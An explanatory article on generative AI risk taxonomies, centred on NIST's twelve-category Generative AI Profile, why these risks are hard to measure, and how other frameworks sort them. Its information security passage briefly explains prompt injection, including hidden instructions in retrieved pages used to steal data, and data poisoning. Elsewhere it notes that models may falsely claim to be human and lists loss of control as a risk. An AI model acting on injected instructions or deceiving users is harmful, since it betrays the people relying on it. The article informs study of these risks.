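# Risk taxonomies for generative AI and the difficulty of measuring the risks

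## What a risk taxonomy is, and what measuring a risk requires

Generative AI systems, such as chatbots, image generators and coding assistants, produce new text, images, sound, video or code by imitating patterns in their training data. A risk taxonomy for these systems is an ordered list of the ways they can do damage, with a rule for deciding where each one belongs. Governments, standards bodies and researchers have drawn up several. In July 2024, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Commerce Department, published a list of twelve risks in its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), a voluntary document called the Generative AI Profile for short.

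Measuring each risk has proved harder than naming it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which over 100 independent experts helped to prepare, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI systems improve rapidly while evidence about their risks arrives slowly and is difficult to assess. Policymakers may lock in measures that do not work if they act early, but waiting for conclusive data may leave the public exposed.

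On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered US federal agencies to replace "AI" with "Super Intelligence" or "SI", on the ground that the new name better describes what the technology can do. Federal documents have used the new terms since then, although *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found both old and new terms on agency websites. The new name covers the same systems, because the order uses the existing legal definition of AI. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the order exempts old rules, contracts and grants.

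### From training data to the person using it

Most chatbots run on a language model, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. The developer first collects a large amount of text, including web pages, books and computer code. A training program then gives the model a passage, has it predict the next token (a word or part of a word), compares the prediction with the actual next token, and adjusts the weights to make the correct token slightly more probable. After enough repetitions, the model can plausibly continue almost any text. Developers call this stage pre-training. The model generates text by repeatedly predicting a token and adding it to the text so far. Image and sound generators use other procedures, but they also learn to approximate the statistical distribution of their training data.

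The prediction step doesn't check whether a sentence is true. Likely continuations are often true, but some are false, and the model can produce both in the same confident tone. NIST calls false or inconsistent content that a model presents with confidence "confabulation". The everyday word is "hallucination", which some commenters objected to because it makes the machine sound human.

A model that has only been pre-trained continues the text it is given, which may not answer a question. Developers therefore adapt it to follow instructions and refuse some requests, typically by training it further on sample answers and on ratings of its own answers. This step is called post-training, and improvements in capability increasingly come from it, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*. A business customer may adapt the model again with its own data.

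A company then has to build a product around the model. To make a health assistant, for example, it writes standing instructions for the model, perhaps connects it to a search engine or patient records, adds filters on inputs and outputs, and designs the interface. Often it has made few of the parts itself. The value chain, meaning the datasets, models, software and firms between raw data and the product, can be long, and the company building the product may know little about the earlier stages. Suppliers' technology may be complex or opaque, as NIST's *Appendix A* warns, and a supplier may tolerate more risk than the company that buys from it.

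Finally, people use the product, and the company should monitor what happens, fix faults and eventually withdraw the system. The system can also affect people who never use it, such as a patient whose doctor reads a machine-written summary of the case. NIST's *Audience* (2023), a chapter of the general AI framework that the Profile supplements, defines the primary audience for risk management as the people who design, develop, deploy, evaluate and operate a system. It recommends keeping those who build a model separate from those who verify it. End users and affected communities, the people most likely to be hurt, belong to a separate audience whose role is to inform the primary one.

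This matters for measurement because participants at different stages have different information. The developer of a general model often cannot know what customers will do with it, and a customer may not realise that its use carries dangers the developer never considered. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), another chapter of the same framework, adds that developer and customer may use incompatible risk metrics, and that measuring a risk early in a system's life can give a different result from measuring it later.

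### Hazard, harm and risk

People use "hazard", "harm" and "risk" interchangeably in conversation, which causes much confusion about AI risk. A hazard is a possible source of damage, a harm is damage done, and a risk combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be.

In *Name it to tame it*, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) uses a chemical plant to distinguish hazard from risk. The hazard is the plant and its chemicals, which are the same wherever the plant stands. The risk of an explosion is greater in a densely populated area because the consequences would be worse. Similarly, a language model that gets 2% of its facts wrong is the same hazard in a pub quiz and in a hospital pharmacy, but it poses quite different risks.

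NIST defines risk as a "composite measure" of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences, adapting the wording from ISO 31000, the international standard on risk management, and from a US government circular on information policy. Those who can suffer the consequences include individuals, groups, organisations, society at large and the environment. The definition leaves open how to combine the two quantities. The simplest way is to multiply them:

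expected harm = probability of the event × size of the harm if it happens

Multiplying probability by severity gives the same result, five expected injuries, for a certain injury to five people and a one-in-a-thousand chance of injuring 5,000. Many people would not treat these risks as equal, and a regulator might reasonably care more about the rare disaster. Still, the calculation shows that a risk estimate needs both numbers. A frightening scenario without a probability is incomplete, and so is an error rate without an account of the errors' consequences.

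Calling something a harm means comparing it with what would have happened otherwise, and for AI that comparison is often unclear. Someone who gets a wrong answer from a chatbot might have got a worse one from a web forum, or a better one from a nurse. NIST deals with this in its discussion of bias by choosing examples in which a person ends up worse off than they would have been with no AI system. Many real cases are harder to judge than these examples.

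### What a list can do

The simplest use of a taxonomy is as a shared vocabulary. If a hospital, its software supplier and a regulator all mean the same thing by "confabulation", they can use the term in a contract or share information about the problem.

A taxonomy also serves as a checklist that can be used to assign work. The Generative AI Profile is largely built this way. NIST tags each suggested action with the risks it addresses. For example, keeping a record of reported errors, near-misses and negative impacts is tagged with confabulation and information integrity (roughly, whether the information in circulation is accurate and traceable, with its uncertainty acknowledged). Under each group of actions, NIST lists the roles concerned, such as deployment staff, domain experts and the people who monitor the running system. An organisation can use the list to check who does each action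 and find any that nobody does.

A taxonomy's headings also help in choosing tests, since a method that suits one risk may be useless for another. Four methods are common. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Red-teaming is a structured exercise in which people, sometimes helped by other AI systems, probe a system for flaws such as false, harmful or discriminatory outputs. A field test has people use the system under realistic conditions and records how they understand its output and what they do next. An incident report documents an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system contributed to actual harm to health, infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment.

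A list of risks does not show how large each risk is. The Profile arranges its twelve headings alphabetically, which is why "CBRN" (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) weapons come first. NIST included only risks for which some empirical evidence existed in mid-2024 and left out more speculative ones, so whether a risk is listed depends on the state of research and does not indicate its size. The number of headings does not measure total risk either, since splitting one heading in two would lengthen the list without adding any risk.

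Risk managers treat identifying risks and estimating their size as separate steps. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) covers the identification of risk sources and possible events in one chapter and the analysis of severity and likelihood in another. When a risk has been identified but can't be measured, according to NIST, this does not imply that the risk is either high or low.

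### A worked example: from false answer to injury

Estimating the size of the risk from confabulation, for example, would require measuring what happens after a model produces false content. According to NIST, the risk arises when users believe the content and then act on it or pass it on. A faulty summary of a patient's records, for instance, could lead a doctor to the wrong diagnosis or treatment. NIST acknowledges that the downstream scale of confabulation is difficult to estimate.

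This example and its figures are invented. An assistant answers 10 million health questions a day, and 2% of its answers are false. Users believe 30% of the false answers and act on 5% of the ones they believe, and 1% of those actions injure someone.

| Step | Share | Number left per day | Share if uncertain by a factor of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant answers a question | | 10,000,000 | |
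| The answer is false | 2% | 200,000 | (taken as known) |
| The user believes it | 30% | 60,000 | 10% to 90% |
| The user acts on it | 5% | 3,000 | 1.7% to 15% |
| The action injures someone | 1% | 30 | 0.33% to 3% |

The chain from output to harm thus ends in 30 injuries a day, or three for every million answers. This estimate is only as reliable as the shares multiplied to get it. Suppose the company is confident only in the 2%, because it paid doctors to grade a large sample of answers, and each of the other three shares could be three times higher or lower. The estimate could then be off by a factor of 27 (3 × 3 × 3) in either direction, which gives a range from about 1 injury a day to 810. The low end would be a small problem for a service of that size, but the high end would be close to 300,000 injuries a year.

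Those extremes require all three guesses to be wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, and each range is a 90% interval with a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the combined 90% interval is narrower. It spans a factor of 3 to the power √3, about 6.7, either way, or roughly 4 to 200 injuries a day. Independence is a generous assumption, because if the company took its guesses about belief and action from a study of unusually trusting volunteers, both would be too high.

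Most tests of generative AI measure only the first share in the table, the 2%. A benchmark of health questions measures it directly, but making the benchmark ten times longer would only make the 2% more precise, without narrowing the range from 1 to 810. Red-teaming can show that the assistant will recommend a dangerous dose under some prompting. This proves that the share of false answers is above zero, but doesn't measure how often ordinary users get one. NIST criticizes current testing more generally because it is often limited to laboratories or benchmark datasets, and the results may not carry over to real conditions. The question of validity is whether a score supports the conclusion someone draws from it, and a score on the 2% supports few conclusions about injuries.

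If nothing else changes, halving the error rate halves the injuries. But NIST notes that people may come to over-rely on these systems as they grow more reliable. If the share of false answers falls from 2% to 1% while the share of those false answers that users believe rises from 30% to 60%, the assistant still injures 30 people a day, even though its benchmark score has improved.

The example is also simpler than any real case. It counts a rash and a death alike as one injury, so it covers likelihood but not yet magnitude. It leaves out users who repeat a false answer to their relatives, as well as the injuries that the same people would have suffered without the assistant, which could exceed 30. Even so, estimating its four shares would require information from several sources. The company can grade answers and count questions, but finding out what users believed and did requires a field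 test or a survey. The injuries are seen in clinics, where a doctor may have no reason to ask whether a chatbot was involved.

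## The twelve risk categories of the US Generative AI Profile

NIST wrote the Generative AI Profile in response to President Biden's Executive Order 14110. The October 2023 order directed the Secretary of Commerce, acting through NIST's director, to develop a generative AI companion to NIST's general guidance, the AI Risk Management Framework. Congress had called for that framework in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. NIST released it in January 2023 after 18 months of work with more than 240 organisations, according to the framework's overview page.

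NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Governing means setting policies and responsibilities, and it applies at every stage. For a particular system, an organisation then maps the context and what could go wrong, measures those risks, and manages them, for instance by reducing, avoiding or accepting them. Each function has numbered subcategories. Map 5.1 calls for a record of the likelihood and magnitude of each identified impact, both of which are needed to estimate expected harm.

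A profile applies these functions to one sector or technology. NIST's public working group on generative AI concentrated on governance, testing before release, disclosure of incidents, and content provenance (tracing where content came from and how people have altered it). NIST published a draft of the profile on 29 April 2024 and the final version on 26 July. Most of the suggested actions deal with the working group's topics, so the advice is much fuller for some risks than for others.

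### Four dimensions of risk

Before listing the categories, NIST says the risks vary by stage, scope, source and time scale. Stage refers to when in a system's life a risk arises, from design to decommissioning. Even switching a system off can do harm, and NIST advises organisations retiring one to consider whether users have become emotionally attached to it.

A risk may involve a single model, one application of it, or the whole ecosystem of organisations that use AI. One ecosystem risk is "algorithmic monoculture", in which many employers or lenders rely on the same model and so make the same mistakes. If the model wrongly rejects an applicant at one bank, it may also reject them at every other bank, and no bank would discover this by testing only its own system.

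The source of a risk may be a model's design or training, its inputs or its outputs. NIST attributes many risks to human behaviour, including unsafe uses by people who mean no harm, and others to the interaction between a person and a system. Risks also differ in time scale. A deepfake, meaning a realistic synthetic image, video or recording, can distress its victim on the day it appears, while disinformation may reduce trust in public institutions over years.

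NIST doesn't give the twelve categories fixed positions on these dimensions, because the positions depend on the model, its training data, who has access to its weights, and what people use it for. The dimensions still help in choosing a measurement. For example, testing a model before release cannot detect a gradual change in public trust.

### Confabulation

NIST counts three kinds of failure as confabulation. A model may confidently present false content, depart from the prompt or other material it received, or contradict something it generated earlier in the same context. A tester needs outside facts to catch false content, but can find departures and contradictions by comparing texts. For example, a model that adds a clause when summarising a contract has departed from its input, even if such clauses are common in other contracts. The rates of these failures can differ, so a vendor that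 reports a "confabulation rate" should specify which failures it counted.

NIST considers confabulation most relevant to open-ended questions with long answers and to subjects that require context or expertise, such as law. It cites research that found legal confabulations were pervasive in the leading language models of the time. Confabulation is mainly a problem in text, since people who ask for a picture often want something that never existed.

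The evidence a reader would use to detect an error may also be false. Models sometimes produce steps that look logical but lead to a wrong answer, or citations that only appear to support it. A language model may also falsely claim to be human. NIST warns that all this can lead people to trust output they should doubt, and describes how far models can deceive people as an emerging area of study. It suggests checking the sources and citations in outputs before release and while the system is in use.

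### Information integrity

NIST's definition of information integrity covers more than accuracy. Adapted from a 2022 White House research roadmap, it concerns how society creates, exchanges and consumes information. High-integrity information separates fact from opinion and fiction, acknowledges uncertainty, can be traced to its source, and makes clear how thoroughly it has been vetted. It also gives readers a reasonable idea of when it will go out of date. An accurate market summary with no date or source would do badly by this standard.

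The risk is that generative AI makes it easier to produce and spread information that lacks these qualities. Some of this is misinformation, which people spread without intending to deceive, and confabulation is one cause of it. Generative AI can also help people who spread disinformation deliberately to target particular demographic groups or create deepfakes, although propaganda images don't have to look real to do well on social media.

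NIST gives the example of a synthetic image of an explosion at the Pentagon, which went viral and briefly caused a fall in the stock market. The effect was unusually easy to see because it showed up in share prices within hours. NIST also worries that false content will make people distrust genuine evidence, but there is no comparable measure of that distrust.

Scoring a model's outputs one at a time can't capture this risk, since the same fake image might be harmless in a film and harmful in a news feed. NIST's suggestions are mostly about provenance techniques such as watermarks, digital fingerprints and metadata (information attached to a file about its origin and history). NIST recommends measuring how often these techniques give false positives or false negatives, and studying how users understand the labels and act on what they see. Low error rates would show that the labels work, but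 not that fewer people believe fakes, especially if people make the fakes with tools that add no label.

### Value chain and component integration

This category covers datasets, pre-trained models and software libraries that a company gets from others and cannot fully trace or check. For example, a supplier may have obtained data improperly, or the buyer may not have vetted the supplier. Older AI systems have this problem too, but NIST argues that generative AI makes it worse. The training data may be too large for people to inspect. Foundation models, the general-purpose models underneath many products, are difficult to train, so companies reuse a limited number of them and may build them into a wide range of other devices and services.

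When a product has many components, it's hard to tell which one caused a fault. If a bank's assistant gives a customer the wrong interest rate, the error may have come from the foundation model, from the data the bank used to adapt it, or from an outdated document that the search tool retrieved. The bank may control only one of these. A flaw in the foundation model could also affect every other company that uses it, which is why NIST describes such models as possible "single points of failure".

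NIST's own example of a faulty component is a test that companies use to choose a model. Commonly used test datasets contain label errors, which are wrong answers in the answer key. A model can lose marks for a correct answer or gain them for an incorrect one, and a company that relies on the scores may pick the worse model.

NIST suggests that companies list their suppliers, negotiate contracts that let them evaluate a supplier's processes, and reassess a model after adapting it. An auditor could check whether a company has done these things, but this would show how the company supervises its suppliers, not how likely a hidden fault is to hurt someone.

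### The other nine categories

Six of the twelve definitions, including the one for information integrity, describe the risk partly as making something easier, such as finding weapons information, attacking computers, or producing violent, abusive or unlawfully copied material. To measure such a risk, a researcher has to compare what people can do with the AI system to what they could already do without it, so testing the model alone is not enough.

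**CBRN information or capabilities.** This category covers easier access to information or design capabilities for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and other dangerous materials. NIST cites research in which language models were little more help than a search engine in planning biological attacks. That finding applies to the models of 2023 and early 2024, not to the much stronger ones that followed. NIST adds that the effect of generative AI depends on what is holding attackers back. A chatbot may help a great deal if they lack information, but less if they lack materials or laboratory skills. Specialised AI tools for chemical and biological design could add capabilities that text-based models don't have.

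**Dangerous, violent, or hateful content.** This category includes threats, incitement, hateful or stereotyping material, and recommendations to commit crimes or self-harm. Developers block many such outputs, but users can sometimes jailbreak a model, which means getting around the restrictions with a carefully designed prompt. Harm can also occur without a malicious user. NIST points to studies in which people in distress told chatbots about mental health problems and reacted badly to unhelpful replies. A test that only counts how often a model produces forbidden content would miss harm from unhelpful replies.

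The **obscene, degrading, and/or abusive content** category mainly concerns synthetic child sexual abuse material and nonconsensual intimate images of adults. NIST cites a report that several commonly used training datasets contained hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse. NIST also notes that synthetic abuse images can do harm even when they resemble no real child, because they take up time investigators need to find real victims. Counting only the identifiable people in the images would therefore underestimate the harm.

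**Information security.** Generative AI can help attackers and is itself a new target. By mid-2024, language models had reportedly found some software vulnerabilities and written code to exploit them. Generative AI systems are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker supplies text that makes a model behave in unintended ways. The attacker can do this indirectly by hiding instructions in a web page or document that the model is likely to retrieve, and researchers have used this indirect method to steal proprietary data. The systems are also vulnerable to data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the training data. NIST keeps a separate taxonomy of such attacks, and the Profile cites an earlier edition of it. In November 2026, NIST (2026) released a new draft of the taxonomy that focuses on AI agents.

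**Data privacy.** Models can memorise personal information in their training data, and researchers have extracted some of it by attacking the models. A model may also infer sensitive information by combining scattered facts that weren't secret. Wrong inferences can harm people too, for instance by contributing to an adverse decision. NIST notes that most developers do not disclose the specific sources of their training data. This makes it difficult for outsiders to judge the extent of the problem, and people often can't find out whether a model has learned from their information.

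**Intellectual property.** Generative AI can make it easier to copy protected works without permission, to plagiarise, or to expose trade secrets. A model that reproduces a memorised passage from a copyrighted book, for example, could infringe the copyright. When NIST published the Profile, there was still debate about the legal status of generated content that resembles a protected work without strictly copying it, and of imitations of a person's voice or likeness. Someone counting infringements would first have to take a position on these disputes.

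**Harmful bias or homogenization.** This category covers biased outputs, systems that work less well for some groups or languages, and outputs that are too uniform. Image generators, for example, underrepresented women, racial minorities and people with disabilities when users asked for pictures of chief executives, doctors, lawyers and judges. Outputs may become more uniform if developers train new models heavily on synthetic data, because less common material can disappear from what the models generate. NIST calls this "model collapse". NIST also acknowledges that people disagree about when a difference between groups is a harm, because the right comparison isn't obvious. A translation tool that works much less well in Quechua than in Spanish may still leave Quechua speakers better off than having no tool.

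**Human-AI configuration** covers the ways in which people and AI systems can work badly together. Users may treat a system as if it were human, become emotionally entangled with it, or defer to it too much, which researchers call automation bias. They can also trust it too little, as in NIST's example of experts who avoid a system and deprive themselves or others of its benefits. Researchers therefore can't interpret a survey that shows rising trust unless they know whether the system deserves that trust.

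**Environmental impacts.** Training and running generative models takes a lot of computing power and energy. One study that NIST cites found that generative tasks, such as summarising a text, used more energy and emitted more carbon than tasks such as classifying one. Smaller versions of a model may use less energy each time they run, although producing them also takes energy. NIST says there is no agreed method for estimating these impacts, so two companies could honestly report different footprints for the same model if one included its training and the other didn't.

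### Overlaps and omissions

NIST labels each risk by its outcome, its object or its source. Intellectual property, for example, is an object that AI may damage, while the value chain is a source of problems. Because the labels describe different aspects of a risk, a single event can fall under several of them. In the faulty patient summary, the false content is a confabulation, the doctor's excessive trust in the summary falls under human-AI configuration, and a defect in the model the hospital bought falls under value chain. If the software makes more mistakes with some groups of patients, harmful bias also applies.

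The same event would count as one incident at a hospital that records one category per event and as four at a hospital that records every relevant category. The difference between their totals would reflect their record-keeping more than their safety. For the same reason, adding up separate estimates of the twelve risks would not give the total risk from generative AI.

In a footnote, NIST offers another possible arrangement, derived partly from the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, which the UK government published in 2024. It sorts the categories into three groups:

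| Group | Categories |
|---|---|
| Technical or model risks | Harmful bias and homogenization; value chain and component integration; confabulation; data privacy; dangerous or violent recommendations |
| Misuse by humans | Information security; information integrity; CBRN information or capabilities; obscene, degrading, and/or abusive content; human-AI configuration; data privacy |
| Ecosystem or societal risks | Data privacy; environmental; intellectual property |

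The new arrangement still has overlaps. Data privacy appears in all three groups, and NIST acknowledges that some risks cut across them. Human-AI configuration appears under misuse, although its definition mainly concerns people who trust or distrust a system in good faith. The final list has no category called "Dangerous or violent recommendations", and hateful content has no obvious place in the table.

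NIST left out speculative risks, so none of the twelve categories covers a system that escapes its operators' control. But the boundary is not very clear, and NIST doesn't specify how much evidence a risk needs to be included. It lists CBRN weapons, yet begins its discussion of them with the words "In the future" and concedes that some of the capabilities it describes were beyond the tools of the time. Researchers had studied this risk but had found little effect so far.

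NIST also gives no category to effects on labour markets or the creative economies, though it mentions both as examples of ecosystem-level impacts. It observes that few studies had looked at generative AI's effect on the labour market, although there were many projections for AI in general.

### How the suggested actions connect to the risks

The largest part of the Profile is a list of 212 suggested actions, arranged by the framework's functions and subcategories. Each has an identifier, such as MS-2.5-003 for the third action under subcategory 2.5 of the measure function. That action is to verify the sources and citations in a system's outputs, and NIST tags it with the risk of confabulation. A company mainly worried about one risk can use the tags to find the relevant actions.

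The number of actions tagged with a risk doesn't indicate the size of that risk. More than 70 actions carry the information integrity tag, compared with 18 for confabulation and four for environmental impacts. Much of the difference comes from the working group's interest in content provenance, which NIST usually tags as information integrity. NIST also left out the framework subcategories that the group's topics did not address, and may add them later.

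Filtering by tag can also hide useful advice. One recommended action is to document every generative AI risk that an organisation can't measure quantitatively and explain why. This applies to all twelve categories, but NIST tags it only with information integrity, so a company filtering for confabulation would not find it. NIST tags another action with "Civil Rights violations", which is not one of the twelve categories. Readers should use the tags as an index and still look through the full list of actions.

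### Why the risks are difficult to estimate

Some of the risks are unknown, and NIST argues that these are difficult to define properly, let alone evaluate, because the future scale, complexity and capabilities of generative AI are uncertain. Other risks are known but hard to estimate because the people involved, uses, inputs and outputs vary so widely. The same chatbot may write a birthday poem for one person and advise another on mixing medicines. An average error rate across all conversations would be a poor measure of the risk in the second case, and the developer may not know how common such cases are.

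The risks are harder to measure when evaluators can't inspect a model's training data. They can't easily determine how much personal or copyrighted material the model has learned from, and they can't rule out contamination, which occurs when the training data contains test questions or answers and inflates the model's score. NIST also calls the science of AI measurement and safety "generally immature", so better access to data would not be enough. Researchers still lack established methods for estimating risk from many kinds of observation.

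In its appendix on testing before release, NIST criticises several common practices. Developers have tested models on video games, intelligence tests and professional licensing exams, but a good result doesn't guarantee that a model is valid or reliable in the corresponding field, because the exams were designed for humans. Someone who passes a bar exam usually has other abilities, such as keeping track of a client's case, that a model with the same score may lack. Jailbreaking tests and other red-teaming may not systematically assess how reliable the system is for ordinary users.

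Prompt sensitivity and the variety of settings in which people use the systems also contribute to the gap between laboratory and real conditions. Prompt sensitivity means that a small change in the wording of a question can change the answer. A benchmark typically uses a fixed wording, while real users phrase the same question in many ways. NIST concludes that current methods can't precisely estimate long-term or ecosystem-level risks and the related political, social and economic effects.

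NIST recommends supplementing laboratory tests with feedback from people outside the development team. Focus groups and small user studies can reveal problems early. Red-teaming results depend on the participants' expertise and background, and human and AI red-teamers may be better at finding different kinds of harm. Field tests with large groups come closest to measuring risk, because they can produce estimates of how likely an impact is in real interactions.

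Rare harms would require very large field tests, though. The invented health assistant described earlier injured three people per million answers, so a field test would have to follow about a million answers to have a 95% chance of including at least one injury. Following up on that many answers would be expensive, and a single injury would still give only a very rough estimate of the rate.

Incident reports could in principle fill the gap, since they come from systems that millions of people already use. But when it published the Profile, NIST found no formal channels for reporting AI incidents. Public databases existed, but their operators decided case by case what to include, and some tracked incidents by the amount of media coverage. A rise in incidents recorded in such a database might reflect more harm or just more media interest. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026),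 which reports on a May 2026 meeting of more than 400 participants, still lists evidence collection, information sharing and a clearer division of responsibilities as areas for further work.

### The Profile since 2024

In January 2025, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which had commissioned the Profile. The Profile was a voluntary document with no legal force, and NIST did not withdraw it. In 2026, NIST's web page for the *AI Risk Management Framework* still listed the Profile as a resource for identifying the risks of generative AI, alongside a notice that the framework was under revision.

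In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to revise the framework to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. That instruction doesn't mention the Profile. If NIST made the same changes there, they would affect at least the discussion of misinformation under information integrity, and possibly the categories for harmful bias and environmental impacts. Organisations that use the Profile as a checklist might stop looking for a risk if its heading were removed.

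On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) announced a draft of the SI (Super Intelligence) Risk Management Framework 2.0 and asked for public comments. The announcement describes the draft as the successor to the AI Risk Management Framework 1.0, and its illustration shows the same four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. The announcement's title and summary mention only the parent framework, so they give no reason to think that NIST has changed the Profile's twelve categories. The Profile may still need updating, because each of its 212 suggested actions is numbered to match a subcategory in version 1.0. If the final version 2.0 renumbers or removes those subcategories, organisations will have to match the actions to the new framework unless NIST does.

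## How other frameworks divide the same risks

NIST's twelve categories overlap because some labels refer to an outcome, some to an object and some to a source. Other organisations have sorted much the same risks by the kind of harm, by what laws and company rules forbid, by what a tester can recognise in a model's output, by how the harm comes about, or by how severe it could be. A risk that is prominent in one list may be missing from another.

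### By kind of harm

Many later lists build on one from the AI laboratory DeepMind, now Google DeepMind. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) described 21 risks in six areas: discrimination, exclusion and toxicity; information hazards, which are mostly leaks of private or sensitive information; misinformation harms; malicious uses; human-computer interaction harms; and automation, access and environmental harms.

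Most of these areas describe what goes wrong, but "malicious uses" depends on someone's intent. A false medical claim belongs under misinformation if the model made a mistake, and under malicious uses if a propagandist asked for it. A reader who believes the claim is equally misled either way. Several later frameworks split risks the same way, which makes their misinformation figures hard to interpret.

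Weidinger and colleagues marked each risk as "observed" or "anticipated". They also separated a risk's area from its point of origin. A leak of private data, for example, originates in the training data, and the developer can respond by cleaning that data, changing the training method or restricting access to the model.

The team finished its work in the summer of 2021, over a year before ChatGPT appeared. It left out harms from training, such as poor working conditions for the people who label data. It also left out risks specific to one application, risks from models that combine text with images or robotics, and risks that depended on capabilities several years away. Later frameworks had to add much of this.

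### By what the rules forbid

*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* bases its taxonomy on rules instead of academic literature. It draws on a line-by-line reading of eight government policies from the EU, the US and China and 16 policies from nine AI companies, and includes every risk that a document explicitly named. It merges different wordings of the same risk. For example, OpenAI prohibited tailored legal, medical or financial advice without review by a qualified professional, while Google's rules for its Gemma models prohibited the unlicensed practice of such professions. The paper treats these as overlapping, but lists accounting and government services separately because only Google mentioned them.

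*AIR-Bench 2024* (2024) is a safety test based on an existing hierarchy of 314 specific risks. The hierarchy groups these risks into 45 categories, then 16, then four: system and operational risks, content safety risks, societal risks, and legal and rights-related risks.

A list made from prohibitions describes how people might misuse a model well, but it covers what a model might do by mistake less fully, because the researchers excluded documents that only outline general faults such as hallucination. They also excluded the policies companies use to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release, where companies usually discuss the most extreme scenarios.

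Of the 45 categories compared, only four appeared in every company's policies: unauthorised privacy violations, types of sensitive data, harassment, and other unlawful or criminal activities. Only the two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Baidu, covered "disrupting social order". No company covered the disempowerment of workers, although President Biden's executive order did. The EU's rules mentioned 23 categories, counting the non-binding passages that explain the rules' aims, but set mandatory requirements for only seven.

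Such a list becomes outdated as the rules change. The only US government document in the comparison was Biden's executive order, which is no longer in force.

### By what a tester can recognise

MLCommons, an industry and academic consortium that publishes computing benchmarks, drew up its AILuminate hazard list for testing chatbots. Version 1.0, from December 2024, has twelve hazards: violent crimes, non-violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, indiscriminate weapons, suicide and self-harm, hate, defamation, privacy, intellectual property, sexual content, and specialised advice.

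AILuminate covers only hazards that an evaluator can recognise by reading the chatbot's reply, so it leaves out environmental damage and job losses, which no single reply would reveal. AILuminate and NIST's list both have twelve headings, but AILuminate has no equivalent for several of NIST's, including confabulation and the value chain.

Lim, Han and colleagues (2025) say in *AssurAI* that they were not trying to create a comprehensive taxonomy when they built their Korean test set. They adapted 30 risks from AIR 2024 and five from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a large database of risks from existing frameworks, and chose them partly by how easily they could construct test data. The 35 risks have no heading for cyberattacks or environmental harm. That may be sensible for a test, but a company can't rely on such a list to decide which risks matter most.

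### By how the harm comes about, and how severe it is

The International AI Safety Report 2026 sorts risks into three groups by how they arise. Malicious use covers crime and harmful content, influence and manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions cover unreliable systems and loss of control. Systemic risks, which come from widespread use, cover effects on the labour market and on human autonomy. The 2025 edition also listed privacy, copyright and the environment as systemic risks.

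China's AI Safety Governance Framework also has three classes of risk. The country's main cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, released version 2.0 on 15 September 2025. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* explains that version 1.0 had separated inherent risks, such as flawed algorithms, from risks in applications. Version 2.0 added "derivative" risks, meaning the broader effects of AI applications on society and the environment. The three classes resemble malfunction, misuse and systemic risk, but they are based on how far a harm is from the technology and depend less on intent.

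The new version also changed in emphasis. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) see growing concern about the abuse of open-source models and about losing control of AI. In *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, published in the state-run China Daily, Jiang (2025) describes the revision as a shift from a static list of risks to managing them throughout a system's life.

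The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, uses severity and scale to decide which risks count. Its safety chapter is for developers of the most capable models, and signatories must always assess four "systemic risks": chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks that meet the legal definition of systemic risk, which covers large-scale effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

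"Systemic" therefore has two meanings. The International AI Safety Report classifies loss of control as a malfunction and a biological attack as malicious use, so neither is systemic there, but the EU Code treats both as systemic. Labour market disruption is systemic in the report but is not among the Code's four risks. A company that says it "has assessed systemic risks" could have done almost entirely different work depending on which document it follows.

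### How the MIT repository collects and sorts risks

The best evidence on how much the frameworks agree comes from the MIT AI Risk Repository, described in *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026). The team searched a database of academic literature and seven preprint servers in April 2024, followed citations and asked experts for suggestions, which produced 17,288 records. Software ranked the records by likely relevance, and the team stopped after screening 7,945. They read 91 documents in full and kept 43. Experts and members of the public later recommended another 122, of which 31 qualified.

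The team included only frameworks in English and excluded those about a single sector or type of risk. A researcher copied the name and description of every risk category from each framework word for word, with a page number. One reviewer then labelled each entry based on its wording, without guessing at what the authors might have meant.

The labels come from two taxonomies. The causal taxonomy has three parts:

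- **Entity:** whether a human or an AI system causes the risk.
- **Intent:** whether the outcome is an expected or unexpected result of pursuing a goal.
- **Timing:** whether the risk occurs before or after deployment.

Each part also has an "other" option for mixed or unclear cases. If a person uses a chatbot to write fake news for political gain, the labels are human, intentional and post-deployment.

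In the 2026 edition, the frameworks attributed 42% of the entries to AI systems and 38% to human decisions. They presented 35% as intentional and 35% as unintentional, and placed 62% after deployment and 13% before it. These figures describe how authors write about risks, not how harm occurs. One author may attribute an event to AI by writing that a model leaks private data, while another attributes the same event to humans by writing that developers trained the model on private data.

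The domain taxonomy sorts risks by hazard and harm into seven domains and 24 subdomains. Slattery and colleagues started with the 2022 version of DeepMind's list, tried to fit the entries into it, and changed it when an entry didn't fit. The entries that most often didn't fit concerned AI safety failures, attacks on AI systems, competition between developers, and failures of governance. The starting list may still influence the result, because the researchers compare all the frameworks using categories developed from one of them. They acknowledge that a starting framework creates a particular "lens".

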